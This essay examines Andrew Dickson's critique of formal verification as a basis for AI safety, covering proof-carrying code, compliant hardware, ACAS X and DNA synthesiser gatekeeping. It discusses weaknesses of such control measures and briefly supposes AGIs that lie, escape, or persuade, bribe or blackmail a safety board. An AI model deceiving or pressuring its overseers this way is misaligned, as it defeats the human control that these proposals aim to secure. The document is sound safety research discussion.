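# Andrew Dickson's critique of provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

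## What was proposed, and what does Dickson deny?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a fully specified system has a stated property. Chip designers have used automated provers routinely since about 2000, and a few teams have proved whole pieces of software correct, such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. Two recent papers propose basing the safety of advanced AI on such proofs. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the organisation Beneficial AI Research, wrote the bolder one, *Provably safe systems* (2023). Both then joined David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and thirteen others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

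Andrew Dickson answered both papers in August 2024 with *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. He thinks formal verification is useful but denies that it will give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term.

### A proof about a small program

Tegmark gave a toy example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2023). He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. The network learned to do this, but nobody could tell how it worked by looking at it. An automated tool then extracted the learned procedure as Python code. A proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, established that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data.

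Testing could not have established that. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 different pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and no computer will ever try them all. A proof by induction covers every pair at once. Binary addition works from the right, one digit at a time, carrying a 1 where necessary. After k steps, let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs, S the number formed by the k digits written so far, and c the carry. The claim to prove is

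A + B = S + c · 2^k.

The equation holds at the start, when everything is zero. Each step adds the next two digits to the carry, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest. If the equation holds before a step, it therefore holds afterward. When the digits run out, the program writes the final carry in front, and the output equals the sum.

The conclusion is certain but narrow. It concerns only whether the program, as the rules of the programming language define it, has the one property that someone wrote down. It does not establish whether the processor will overheat or the user typed in the right numbers.

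### Proof-carrying code on hardware that demands proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across virtually all intellectual tasks. Their basic building block is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a given specification when run, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. A checker for Metamath, one of the standard proof languages, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, and people would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

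Software checks are of little use if an attacker can run the program elsewhere, so the second element is provably compliant hardware, meaning chips and devices proved to operate only under specified rules. A compliant graphics processor would not run code without a valid proof. A compliant drone or laboratory machine would check a rule before acting, for instance that a regulator had signed the request, and would erase its cryptographic keys if its sensors detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global industry standard for such hardware, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories and then covering the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. The first applications they list include AI that expires on a set date, AI that works only in a permitted location, and processors that stop when a regulator cuts off their supply of digital tokens.

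They also expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. They call this prediction controversial. Other AI systems would instead distil what a network has learned into conventional code, as in the addition example, though adding numbers is very far from everything a large language model can do.

Their title calls this the only path to controllable AGI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that computers have finitely many states, and infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, then some way to violate it exists, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find and a malicious one will use. This inference holds for a digital system that the axioms describe completely.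 For a physical device, a missing proof shows only that the property fails in some situation the axioms allow, which the real device may never enter. The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone can find a proof that exists. Their more practical argument does not rely on Gödel's theorem. A clever adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs about whether a system is safe, but cannot make a false theorem pass a correct proof checker.

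### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a broader family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe (GS) AI. Three components give a GS AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification, and ideally issues a proof certificate that anyone can check by computer.

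One of their examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of rules covering traffic law and physical harm. Its world model is a set of traffic scenarios, with models of other road users, the weather and the car's own parts, some of them learned from data. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't.

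The authors grade each component by how much safety it would bring if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models verified as sound abstractions of physical law; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
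| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are easy to formalise | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a calculation that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

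They write that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the endless calculation has covered so far. A high mark on one of the three scales does not make up for a low mark on another. For example, a flawless level 9 proof about an unexamined black-box simulator is no more reliable than the simulator.

### Dickson's thesis

Dickson argues that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone cannot crash, several examples of such proofs should come to mind, because they would be worth a great deal of money with or without AGI. He says none do for any engineered system in the physical world. Omohundro, replying under the post, accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of big obstacles, but expected both the need and the tools to change rapidly.

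Dickson then sets out five limitations:

1. Proofs apply to symbols and rules, so we will get no strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.
2. Most of the AI threats that matter most are too complex to model formally, which rules out strong proofs about them.
3. Even a good model needs detailed measurements of the initial conditions, the state from which its predictions start, and for most threats these will not be available in the near term.
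4. AI will not give major help with the modelling until it is superintelligent, if then, and that is too late.
5. A proof about a physical system means little unless someone keeps inspecting the system, intensively and continuously, to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

This thesis depends heavily on the word "near-term", but Dickson doesn't say what dates it covers. He argues that proponents overlook or badly underestimate known engineering problems, and that serious threats, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, are already here or will arrive before anyone solves those problems. He does not argue that the proposals are impossible in principle.

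Dickson expects verification to make self-driving cars and drones safer, which he thinks could save thousands of lives a year. The proofs would run on board and concern the vehicle's approximate model of its surroundings. He also wants developers to verify the code of powerful AI systems, since these may soon run power plants and water treatment works. His advice to look beyond formal verification applies to the most dangerous threats.

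### What the Perseverance proof covered

Dickson's main example is the 2021 landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck, which, according to Dickson, gave them a guarantee that bugs would not make the lander's onboard software fail. They had no proof about the descent through the atmosphere, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

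Dickson's source describes an even narrower use of formal verification. In *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, Hupcey and Campbell describe the navigation system that compared camera images of the ground with stored maps during the final descent. The engineers used formal tools on the logic of one configurable chip in that system, which timed the sensor data and processed the images. They checked that signals passing between parts of the chip with different clocks would not leave it in an unpredictable state, that its reset signals worked, and that the design had no errors for any legal input. Hupcey and Campbell report no proof about the programs on the flight processor next to it. Campbell works for Siemens EDA, which sells the tools, so he had no reason to understate what they did. The engineers proved less than Dickson thought, so correcting his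 mistake strengthens his argument.

He uses Mars missions to estimate the size of the gap. About half have failed, he writes, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. Out of 100 missions, 50 would fail, 10 of them because of software. Perfect software would still leave at least 40 failures, since a probe saved from a programming error could be lost to something else.

For the 20%, he relies on *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (2021), which classifies the faults of failed probes launched between 1960 and 2020. This figure is a share of failures, so it can be calculated from a sample of failed probes, but the 50% also requires a count of successes. The records are incomplete because space agencies never published the causes of many early losses. A tally that starts in 1960 also gives the first Soviet and American attempts the same weight as Perseverance. Both percentages are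 therefore best treated as rough estimates. Dickson's point would hold even if they were quite different, as long as most failed missions fail for reasons outside the code.

The Perseverance example shows how little of a physical mission today's proofs cover. It is weaker evidence about how much proofs could cover, because the engineers never tried to verify the rest, and Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending verification to hardware.

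### Did anyone promise zero failures?

Dickson writes that advocates of GS AI mostly do not talk about estimates, and believe in proofs that can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. If he is right about what they believe, a single failure caused by a short circuit would prove them wrong. In a comment on the post, Agustín Martinez Suñe called Dickson's description neither accurate nor fair. He pointed out that the specification may contain probabilities, and that the verifier may prove that the chance of failure stays below a stated figure.

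Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, made the same objection at more length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that Dickson offers a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, and she distinguishes three kinds of result. A yes-or-no proof can establish that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. A proved bound can establish that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A convergence result is weaker because it shows only that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough. Trust in the current figure grows with computing time, but at any given moment the calculation may have missed a way the system could fail. Ammann places convergence results at levels 6 and 7 of the verifier scale, below the level 8 that she and her co-authors set for strong guarantees. Only yes-or-no proofs and proved bounds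 therefore meet the demand that Dickson is testing.

Dickson replied to Martinez Suñe that the possibility of weaker guarantees changes little. He argued that a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not safe in any useful sense when a single failure could be a catastrophe and people are trying to cause one. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves stress that adversaries will search for inputs that testers missed. Dickson concluded that useful bounds must be at or very close to 100% safety, and he asked for a counterexample.

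Dickson is right about the stakes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%, and a determined attacker does better by choosing attempts carefully. But "very close to" is a bigger concession than Dickson acknowledges. Engineers can include the defective transistor in the model and allow for it if they must prove a failure rate below one in a million, but not if they must prove a rate of zero. He added, as a hunch, that even a bound of 50% would probably take nearly as much modelling as one close to certainty. Ammann's answer to this depends on deliberately coarse models that allow for everything the real system can do, and perhaps more.

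Dickson's reading fits the 2023 paper well, but the other paper less well. In the 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must run only versions that provably obey those requirements, and they compare the guarantees of compliant hardware to laws of physics. The paper mentions proofs of probability bounds only in a closing list of research problems. Tegmark makes both kinds of claim within a few minutes of his talk. He first describes harm as "impossible according to the laws of physics", and later asks that the law forbid AGI without "quantitative safety bounds at least", as it does for medicines. Omohundro was plainer in a comment under Dickson's post, writing that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures" and that the aim is to bound their probability accurately and limit the damage.

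Dickson's reading that the proposals promise zero failures does not fit the 2024 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues count a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation as a full guarantee. Where they mention a failure probability of zero, they add that it is relative to the world model. In a footnote, they calculate how much confidence a perfect proof deserves when the model may be wrong. If the chance of a modelling error is at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 0.1% chance of error per step and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The passage Dickson quotes as evidence for the zero-failure claim comes from the 2023 paper alone, and another commenter complained that he had treated the two proposals as essentially the same.

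Some supporters of GS AI also faulted the earlier paper, by Tegmark and Omohundro. Quinn Dougherty (2024), in *July 2024 Welcome Edition*, the first issue of a newsletter on the subject, had praised the proposals for a "swiss cheese" attitude, in which every layer of defence has holes and safety comes from stacking several. The August issue discussed Dickson's post and agreed with much of it. It argued that Tegmark and Omohundro had failed to convey this attitude and had sounded too much like people who would write down the right specification and prove the software correct. It suggested that Dickson could be satisfied by an assurance that GS AI is one layer among several. The 2024 paper gives that assurance where it recommends "defence in depth" and a portfolio of methods.

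In the discussion under Ammann's reply, one commenter who favours the layered view conceded that it makes "guaranteed safe" a misnomer. Another answered that the layers belong to the whole portfolio of AI safety work, and that GS AI by itself is not a Swiss-cheese approach.

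## Can a proof guarantee anything about the physical world?

The first limitation Dickson identifies is that a proof about a car applies only to somebody's description of the car. His test case is the autonomous vehicle, where strong guarantees ought to have appeared first because lives depend on it, it relies heavily on machine learning, and developers have spent a lot of money on it. He quotes a survey by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), on how uncertainty builds up in such a vehicle. The sensors are noisy and miss part of the scene, the perception software estimates what they picked up, and the planner acts on those estimates. Seshia and colleagues, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, add that designers may not know how many other road users to include in the model, let alone how they will behave.

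Advocates of robotaxis argue from their safety record instead. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, for example, argues for the operator Waymo using the company's safety data, including a 2023 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re.

Dickson's third limitation is that even a perfect model needs data about the starting state of what it models. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole. The sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and its data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. The software that traced the cells made mistakes, and people had corrected only a few hundred cells by hand. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought an entire brain was unlikely to be mapped within the next few decades. Dickson concludes that we will lack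 the data for strong guarantees against most AI threats, because most of them involve people.

The brain map is good evidence that nobody will soon be able to predict exactly what a person does, but the people who replied to Dickson mostly deny that a safety proof needs exact prediction.

### Known physics, springs and bridges

Omohundro began by citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The claim covers energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, away from extreme environments such as black holes. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. One commenter offered to bet against Carroll's claim.

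The more damaging objection was that nobody can calculate everyday events from these laws. Even a commenter who defended Carroll's claim thought simulating a single oxygen nucleus from its quarks was far beyond today's supercomputers. Engineers use layers of simpler theories instead, and the defender and a sceptical commenter disagreed about how well each layer is grounded in the one below. The defender said that physicists generally know what each simplification leaves out and can check whether it matters. The sceptic replied that engineers choose their simplifications case by case, fit them to measurements, and overbuild to cover the rest. The sceptic added that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure.

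If Carroll's claim is correct, no unknown force will bring down a bridge. But a proof requires a model of the bridge with a known margin of error, which the claim doesn't provide. The commenter who defended the physics probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

Omohundro's next point was better. A proof can limit what a system will do without simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys m·a = −k·x, where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. With v for the speed, the total energy is

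E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The rate of change of E is v(ma + kx), which is zero by the first equation, so E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). If the energy is at most 2 joules and the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the weight will never move more than 20 cm from its rest position. We only need an upper limit on the energy to show this, without measuring the weight's starting position or speed. This directly answers Dickson's third limitation, at least for springs.

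Another commenter doubted that anything so neat exists for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail. He would constrain the systems and prove that they stay within those constraints.

His third example was bridges. The world has about five million of them, some have stood for centuries, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers achieve this with design rules, tables of material properties and an understanding of where their equations stop being valid. Omohundro proposed writing such rules in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An AI that designed a bridge would have to prove that its design follows the rules, as with proof-carrying code.

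A commenter answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and look for places where the rules don't capture what holds a bridge up. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He had meant only that formal methods could match current practice, and that safety against an adversary would need proofs covering every action a specified class of attackers could take.

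His own example of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore shows how much depends on that specification. The bridge collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck a pier, killing six people. A proof that the 1970s design followed its rules would have helped only if the rules had covered a collision with such a ship. Bridges are a fair counterexample to Dickson's phrase "rough approximations", because good engineering models stay reliable for a very long time, but they are weak evidence that proofs could protect against the threats that led Tegmark and Omohundro to ask for them.

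### What Gödel's theorem leaves out

Omohundro also argued that the general approach is necessary, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a formal proof exists for any safety property that "actually holds for a system". This repeats the 2023 paper's argument and has the same gap for physical devices, because the theorem covers only what is true in every situation the axioms allow, and a real machine may not satisfy the axioms.

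A safe structure may have no proof of safety, and a valid proof may exist for an unsafe one. Suppose the axioms for a bridge include only one about its steel, that it withstands a stress of at least 250 megapascals. The heaviest traffic produces 280, and the steel actually withstands 300. The bridge is safe, but this can't be proved because the axioms also allow steel that would fail. Now suppose that traffic produces at most 200 and that rust has weakened one beam to 150. The bridge falls down despite a valid proof of safety from the axioms.

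Rowhammer, a real attack on computer memory that Omohundro himself discusses, shows how a valid proof can fail to apply to the actual machine. In the digital description of a memory chip, a bit changes only when a program writes to it. Attackers found that reading certain cells over and over flips bits in nearby cells, and they have used this to steal cryptographic keys. Omohundro proposes modeling the electrical effects too and rewriting programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns. This might well work against Rowhammer, but an engineer cannot use the completeness theorem to determine when the axioms include everything an attacker can use.

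Omohundro's more modest argument still holds. Complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so a designer who cannot explain why a system is safe should worry. This is sensible engineering advice that doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

### Models that allow for more than can happen

Ammann replies, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that the model can be a sound overapproximation, which must include every outcome that could happen but may also include some that couldn't. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the thermometer reads 12 or 49. The model can use probabilities where they are known and, where they are not, allow a range of possibilities without guessing which is likelier.

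Let M be the set of all the ways the world might behave according to the model. If a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε for every member of M, and the world's real behavior is in M, then the real probability of harm is also at most ε. This holds even if nobody knows which member of M is the real one. M can also cover unknown starting conditions, so Ammann denies that her approach depends on complete measurements.

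Everything now depends on whether reality is in M. Take an illustration with invented numbers. The verifier proves that ε is one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If we assume the worst, that a wrong model always leads to harm, the overall probability of harm is at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%.

A proof a thousand times stronger, with ε at one in a billion, would still leave the total at about 1%. The verifier cannot produce the 1% figure, because that figure concerns how well the model fits the world, so somebody has to estimate it from experiments and experience. Dickson is therefore right that every physical guarantee depends on an estimate, though the proof reduces what has to be estimated to one question.

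The easy way to ensure that M contains reality is to put nearly everything in it, but then the verifier can prove nothing useful. One commenter, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, called it "risible" to claim that people can feasibly build sound models that still allow useful proofs. Another asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Someone suggested treating people as safe from manipulation as long as an AI sends them fewer than a set number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows what the limit should be. Ammann herself limits the approach to fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

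She also points out that a model can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part. Modelling the rubber as three springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody proved a limit on that model's error, so it is evidence that simple models can work, not yet that they can be sound.

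### Taking over in time

When a model may be wrong, engineers can add a runtime monitor like the one in Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car, which hands over to a backup when the sensor readings stop matching the model. The commenter who called the sound models risible liked this idea, but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection fails if the guarantee depends on the model being right, because the monitor checks that condition. In the example above, a monitor and backup that averted harm in 99% of cases where the model was wrong would cut the total risk of harm from about 1% to about 0.01%.

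Ammann describes an arrangement called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a more conservative backup. The backup has to take over while it can still help, so the verification has to show that it could still make the system safe. This verification covers only a couple of steps ahead, and nobody has to prove that the advanced controller will always keep the system safe.

Suppose, for example, that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall. Its backup controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The car checks its position every half second, or every 10 metres at this speed. At 55 metres from the wall, it calculates that it will be 45 metres away after one step and 35 after two. The second position is too close, so the backup takes over after the next step and stops the car 5 metres from the wall.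 Each check looks only one second ahead, but the car never leaves the region from which it can stop, however long it drives. Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods is therefore weak where such a backup exists.

On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop, so the guarantee would not hold unless the model allowed for ice. The method also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping the car at the roadside. There is no such fallback for a virus after its release, because nobody can recall it.

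### What the ACAS X proof assumed

Dickson wrote that no physical system comes with proofs of the kind he was discussing. A commenter offered as a counterexample ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to stop aircraft colliding. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or keep within a limit on vertical speed. It gets this advice from an enormous table of scores that a computer optimised in advance. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set out to prove when the advice is safe. They worked with the developers and defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

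Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot can obey in infinitely many ways. The slowest is to accelerate upward at a quarter of the strength of gravity until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute, then hold that rate. This traces a curve, and every other permitted path is on or above it. An intruder that stays below or to the side of the danger zone around each point on the curve is therefore safe from an aircraft on any permitted path, for unlimited time. The researchers checked this with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

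The model replaces the pilot with two numbers, a reaction time of at most five seconds and a minimum acceleration. This is a sound overapproximation, and it can be used to prove something useful without mapping the pilot's brain. Dickson's third limitation doesn't apply when a person affects the outcome only through a few quantities that someone can bound.

The proof assumes that pilots obey the warning system, so it doesn't cover a pilot who obeys an air traffic controller instead. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an older warning system and a controller gave conflicting advice. Jeannin and colleagues also assumed that the system knows every position and speed perfectly, that neither aircraft turns, and that there is only one intruder, which keeps a constant vertical speed.

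They then compared the proved conditions with the real table at all 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice in it. Assuming a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table's advice failed the conditions in 2.3% of the combinations even though some other advice would have passed. The other 97.7% included situations in which no available advice would pass, so not all of them were safe. In one failure, an aircraft was about to climb through the intruder's altitude when the table's advice was to stop climbing. The aircraft levelled off in the intruder's path, and the two collided about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this mainly to poor timing estimates in the table, and that part of the system was later improved.

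Many of the failures were false alarms. The conditions conservatively treated each piece of advice as final, although ACAS X can change it every second. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, allowed for one later correction, the number of failures fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how they modelled the pilot. They also described their check of the table as a thorough test rather than a verification, because in flight ACAS X interpolates between the entries they checked.

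Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later removed some of the assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), they treated the intruder as an opponent in a game, free to manoeuvre within limits, and proved the conditions under which the pilot can always avoid it. They still had to assume a limit on the intruder's vertical acceleration, since no strategy can always protect an aircraft from a more agile one. They considered it infeasible to verify the ACAS X implementation directly.

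These proofs are also starting to take less human work. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and a newer method automatically derives a usable description of the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety proof from one description of that region to another without starting again.

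The ACAS X proof shows that Dickson undervalued proofs about models. It covered infinitely many flight paths over unlimited time, and it exposed a dangerous flaw in a real system while the developers could still fix it. It does not refute his first limitation, though, because nobody has proved that real aircraft carrying ACAS X will never collide.

### Can a self-driving car be provably safe?

A month after Dickson's post, another LessWrong post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, took up his test case. The words "Modulo Assumptions" were added to the title later. The author proposed building the system from the bottom up, with a verified operating-system core, sensors with known failure rates, and a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). An unverified neural network could do the driving, while simpler, verified code blocked any action that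 broke the rules.

RSS works rather like the braking car above. For example, a car near a pedestrian must drive so that, even if it accelerated throughout its response time and then braked, it would still stay at least 50 cm away. RSS aims to keep the car from ever causing an accident, but no driving rule can stop another driver from ramming it.

The post originally claimed that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A commenter, Oliver, called this obviously false because the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road's layout, and pedestrians do not follow RSS. Dickson pointed to the underlying paper's treatment of pedestrians, but changed "have" to "cause" and added several exceptions. Oliver was right about the original sentence. He also identified the remaining dispute over whether a result about rule-following cars and pedestrians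 in a simplified world holds on a real street.

Tom Dietterich, another commenter, argued that a proof cannot give a complete guarantee about the physical world. A self-driving car would have to know how uncertain it is about unfamiliar things, such as a new kind of scooter or a kangaroo, and he believes no method can guarantee that. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author agreed and changed the title.

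The same standard applies to the verified code meant to restrain the neural network. One commenter expected this code either to forbid so much that the car could not drive well or to permit actions that nobody could prove safe. The author replied that most of the rules amount to limits on speed and distance, which are easy to check, but conceded that this was the hardest part of the plan and still had unsolved problems.

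## Can harm be specified well enough to prove a DNA synthesiser safe?

A rule for a car can limit its speed and its distance from a pedestrian, but Dickson's second limitation is about harms that are much harder to put into a rule. His main example is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA to match a sequence typed into a computer. Medical researchers use them routinely, but a terrorist might use one to help make a dangerous virus. A safe synthesiser would have to block that use while still making the DNA that medical researchers need.

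### Simulating a cell and simulating a body

Dickson says the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect the human body is to simulate both in full over several years. To show how far off this is, he cites a 2022 University of Illinois simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells. At one point he mistakenly calls the simulated cell human, which understates the gap, because it was a "minimal cell", a bacterium with little more than the genes it needs to grow and divide.

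Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), at the same university, have since simulated this bacterium's whole life cycle. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* describes their model of its metabolism, growth, DNA copying and division. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the 105-minute cycle took six days to compute, with one graphics processor for copying the DNA and another for everything else. Over repeated runs, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. A review, *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (2026), calls the work a notable advance. The model averages the motion of each molecule instead of following its atoms. The researchers also refined it repeatedly against experiments, which may partly explain the close match in timing.

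Six days is 8,640 minutes, so the simulation ran about 82 times slower than the real cell. Even if every human cell were as simple as this bacterium, which has fewer than 500 genes, simulating one year of a body's life would take 82 years and 72 trillion processors, two for each cell.

Even such a simulation would not be a proof, because it would show only what happened to one body from one starting state, and a guarantee has to cover everyone. Dickson is right that nobody will prove a sequence harmless by simulation, but some useful proofs may not need one.

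### Harm somewhere else

Dickson makes a similar argument about proving that a chatbot will never misinform anyone. A user might post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. The developer can't know who will see the answer, and so can't know whose minds to model. Misinformation is also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and a rule against false statements would miss it.

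Ammann largely agrees. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she writes that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally, and she does not recommend GS AI for building safe chatbots. Tegmark and Omohundro had made a narrower suggestion, that bots should be unable to manipulate the media "without proof of humanness". This might keep out large numbers of fake accounts, but it would not stop people from spreading misinformation themselves.

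A commenter who likes proof-carrying code explained why the same difficulty arises even in software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because the proof needs only the program and the rule. It is harder to prove that the program will never damage anything elsewhere, because ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in an old, remote database server. To rule this out, the programmer would need a description of every server the program might contact, including its bugs. Forbidding the program to affect anything at all would prevent the damage but make the program useless.

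The commenter expected the problem to be much harder for DNA. Engineers can at least copy a database server exactly and reproduce its bugs, which nobody can do with a human body. Omohundro and Ammann both respond by replacing the claim about harm with a narrower one.

### What the two papers proposed

Another commenter complained that Dickson had criticised a harder version of the idea than anyone had proposed. Omohundro made a similar objection in a comment under Ammann's reply, writing that he and his co-authors "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe for people.

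The papers don't support this. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would not synthesise its designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and that "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety". They also listed DNA synthesisers among the devices that compliant hardware should protect, for instance by requiring a regulator's signature. Their paper thus contained both the signature scheme that Omohundro now defends and the more ambitious claim.

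The 2024 paper, which Omohundro also co-wrote, is more explicit. In Example 4.7, which Dickson read correctly, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a system that refuses sequences usable for making "pathogens, toxic chemicals, or other substances potent to negatively affect human health". It must also recognise and accept beneficial sequences, so a machine that refused everything would fail. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. For any sequence, a "bioengineering agent" verifies that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative bound. Meeting a bound is easier than proving complete harmlessness, but it still requires a sound model of how molecules cause disease.

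### Approval by signature

In Omohundro's narrower proposal, people would judge whether a DNA sequence is harmful, which he agrees AI cannot yet do. A safety board would review sequences and sign the ones it approved, and synthesisers would make only those. He compares this with biohazard laboratories, where committees already have to approve risky work. The synthesiser's controller would act as a gatekeeper, a trusted component that lets an AI's output take effect only if it passes a check.

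Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The board keeps its private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for each approved sequence. The synthesiser holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If someone changes a single letter of the sequence, the signature no longer fits. Let s be a sequence, σ a signature and pk the board's public key. Engineers then have to prove that

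if the machine makes s, it has received some σ for which Verify(pk, s, σ) is true.

This statement doesn't mention viruses or people. It is the kind of property that programmers already know how to prove about software.

It also relies heavily on the board's judgment. If the board approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it without violating the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that AGIs may persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and that small groups with a lot of power become targets, and a safety board is such a group. Requiring signatures from several independent boards would help, but a false argument that a sequence is harmless might convince all of them.

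The signatures rest on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved. Omohundro pointed out in a comment on Dickson's post that much public-key cryptography is secure only if certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard. In 2022, Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to recover a secret key of the Rainbow signature scheme at its lowest security level. Rainbow was then a finalist to become a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. A synthesiser that might stay in use for decades would therefore need a way to change its signature scheme, and engineers would have to secure that mechanism too.

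The biggest practical burden falls on research into new sequences. A protein made of 300 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has 300 × 19 = 5,700 variants that differ by one amino acid and about 16 million that differ by two. No board could review these one at a time. It could approve whole families of sequences by a general rule, but then somebody would have to show that everything the rule allows is safe, which would again require understanding the biology. Omohundro accepts this burden. He thinks people should be extremely conservative about anything whose safety is unclear, and that whoever wants to make it should have to demonstrate that it is safe.

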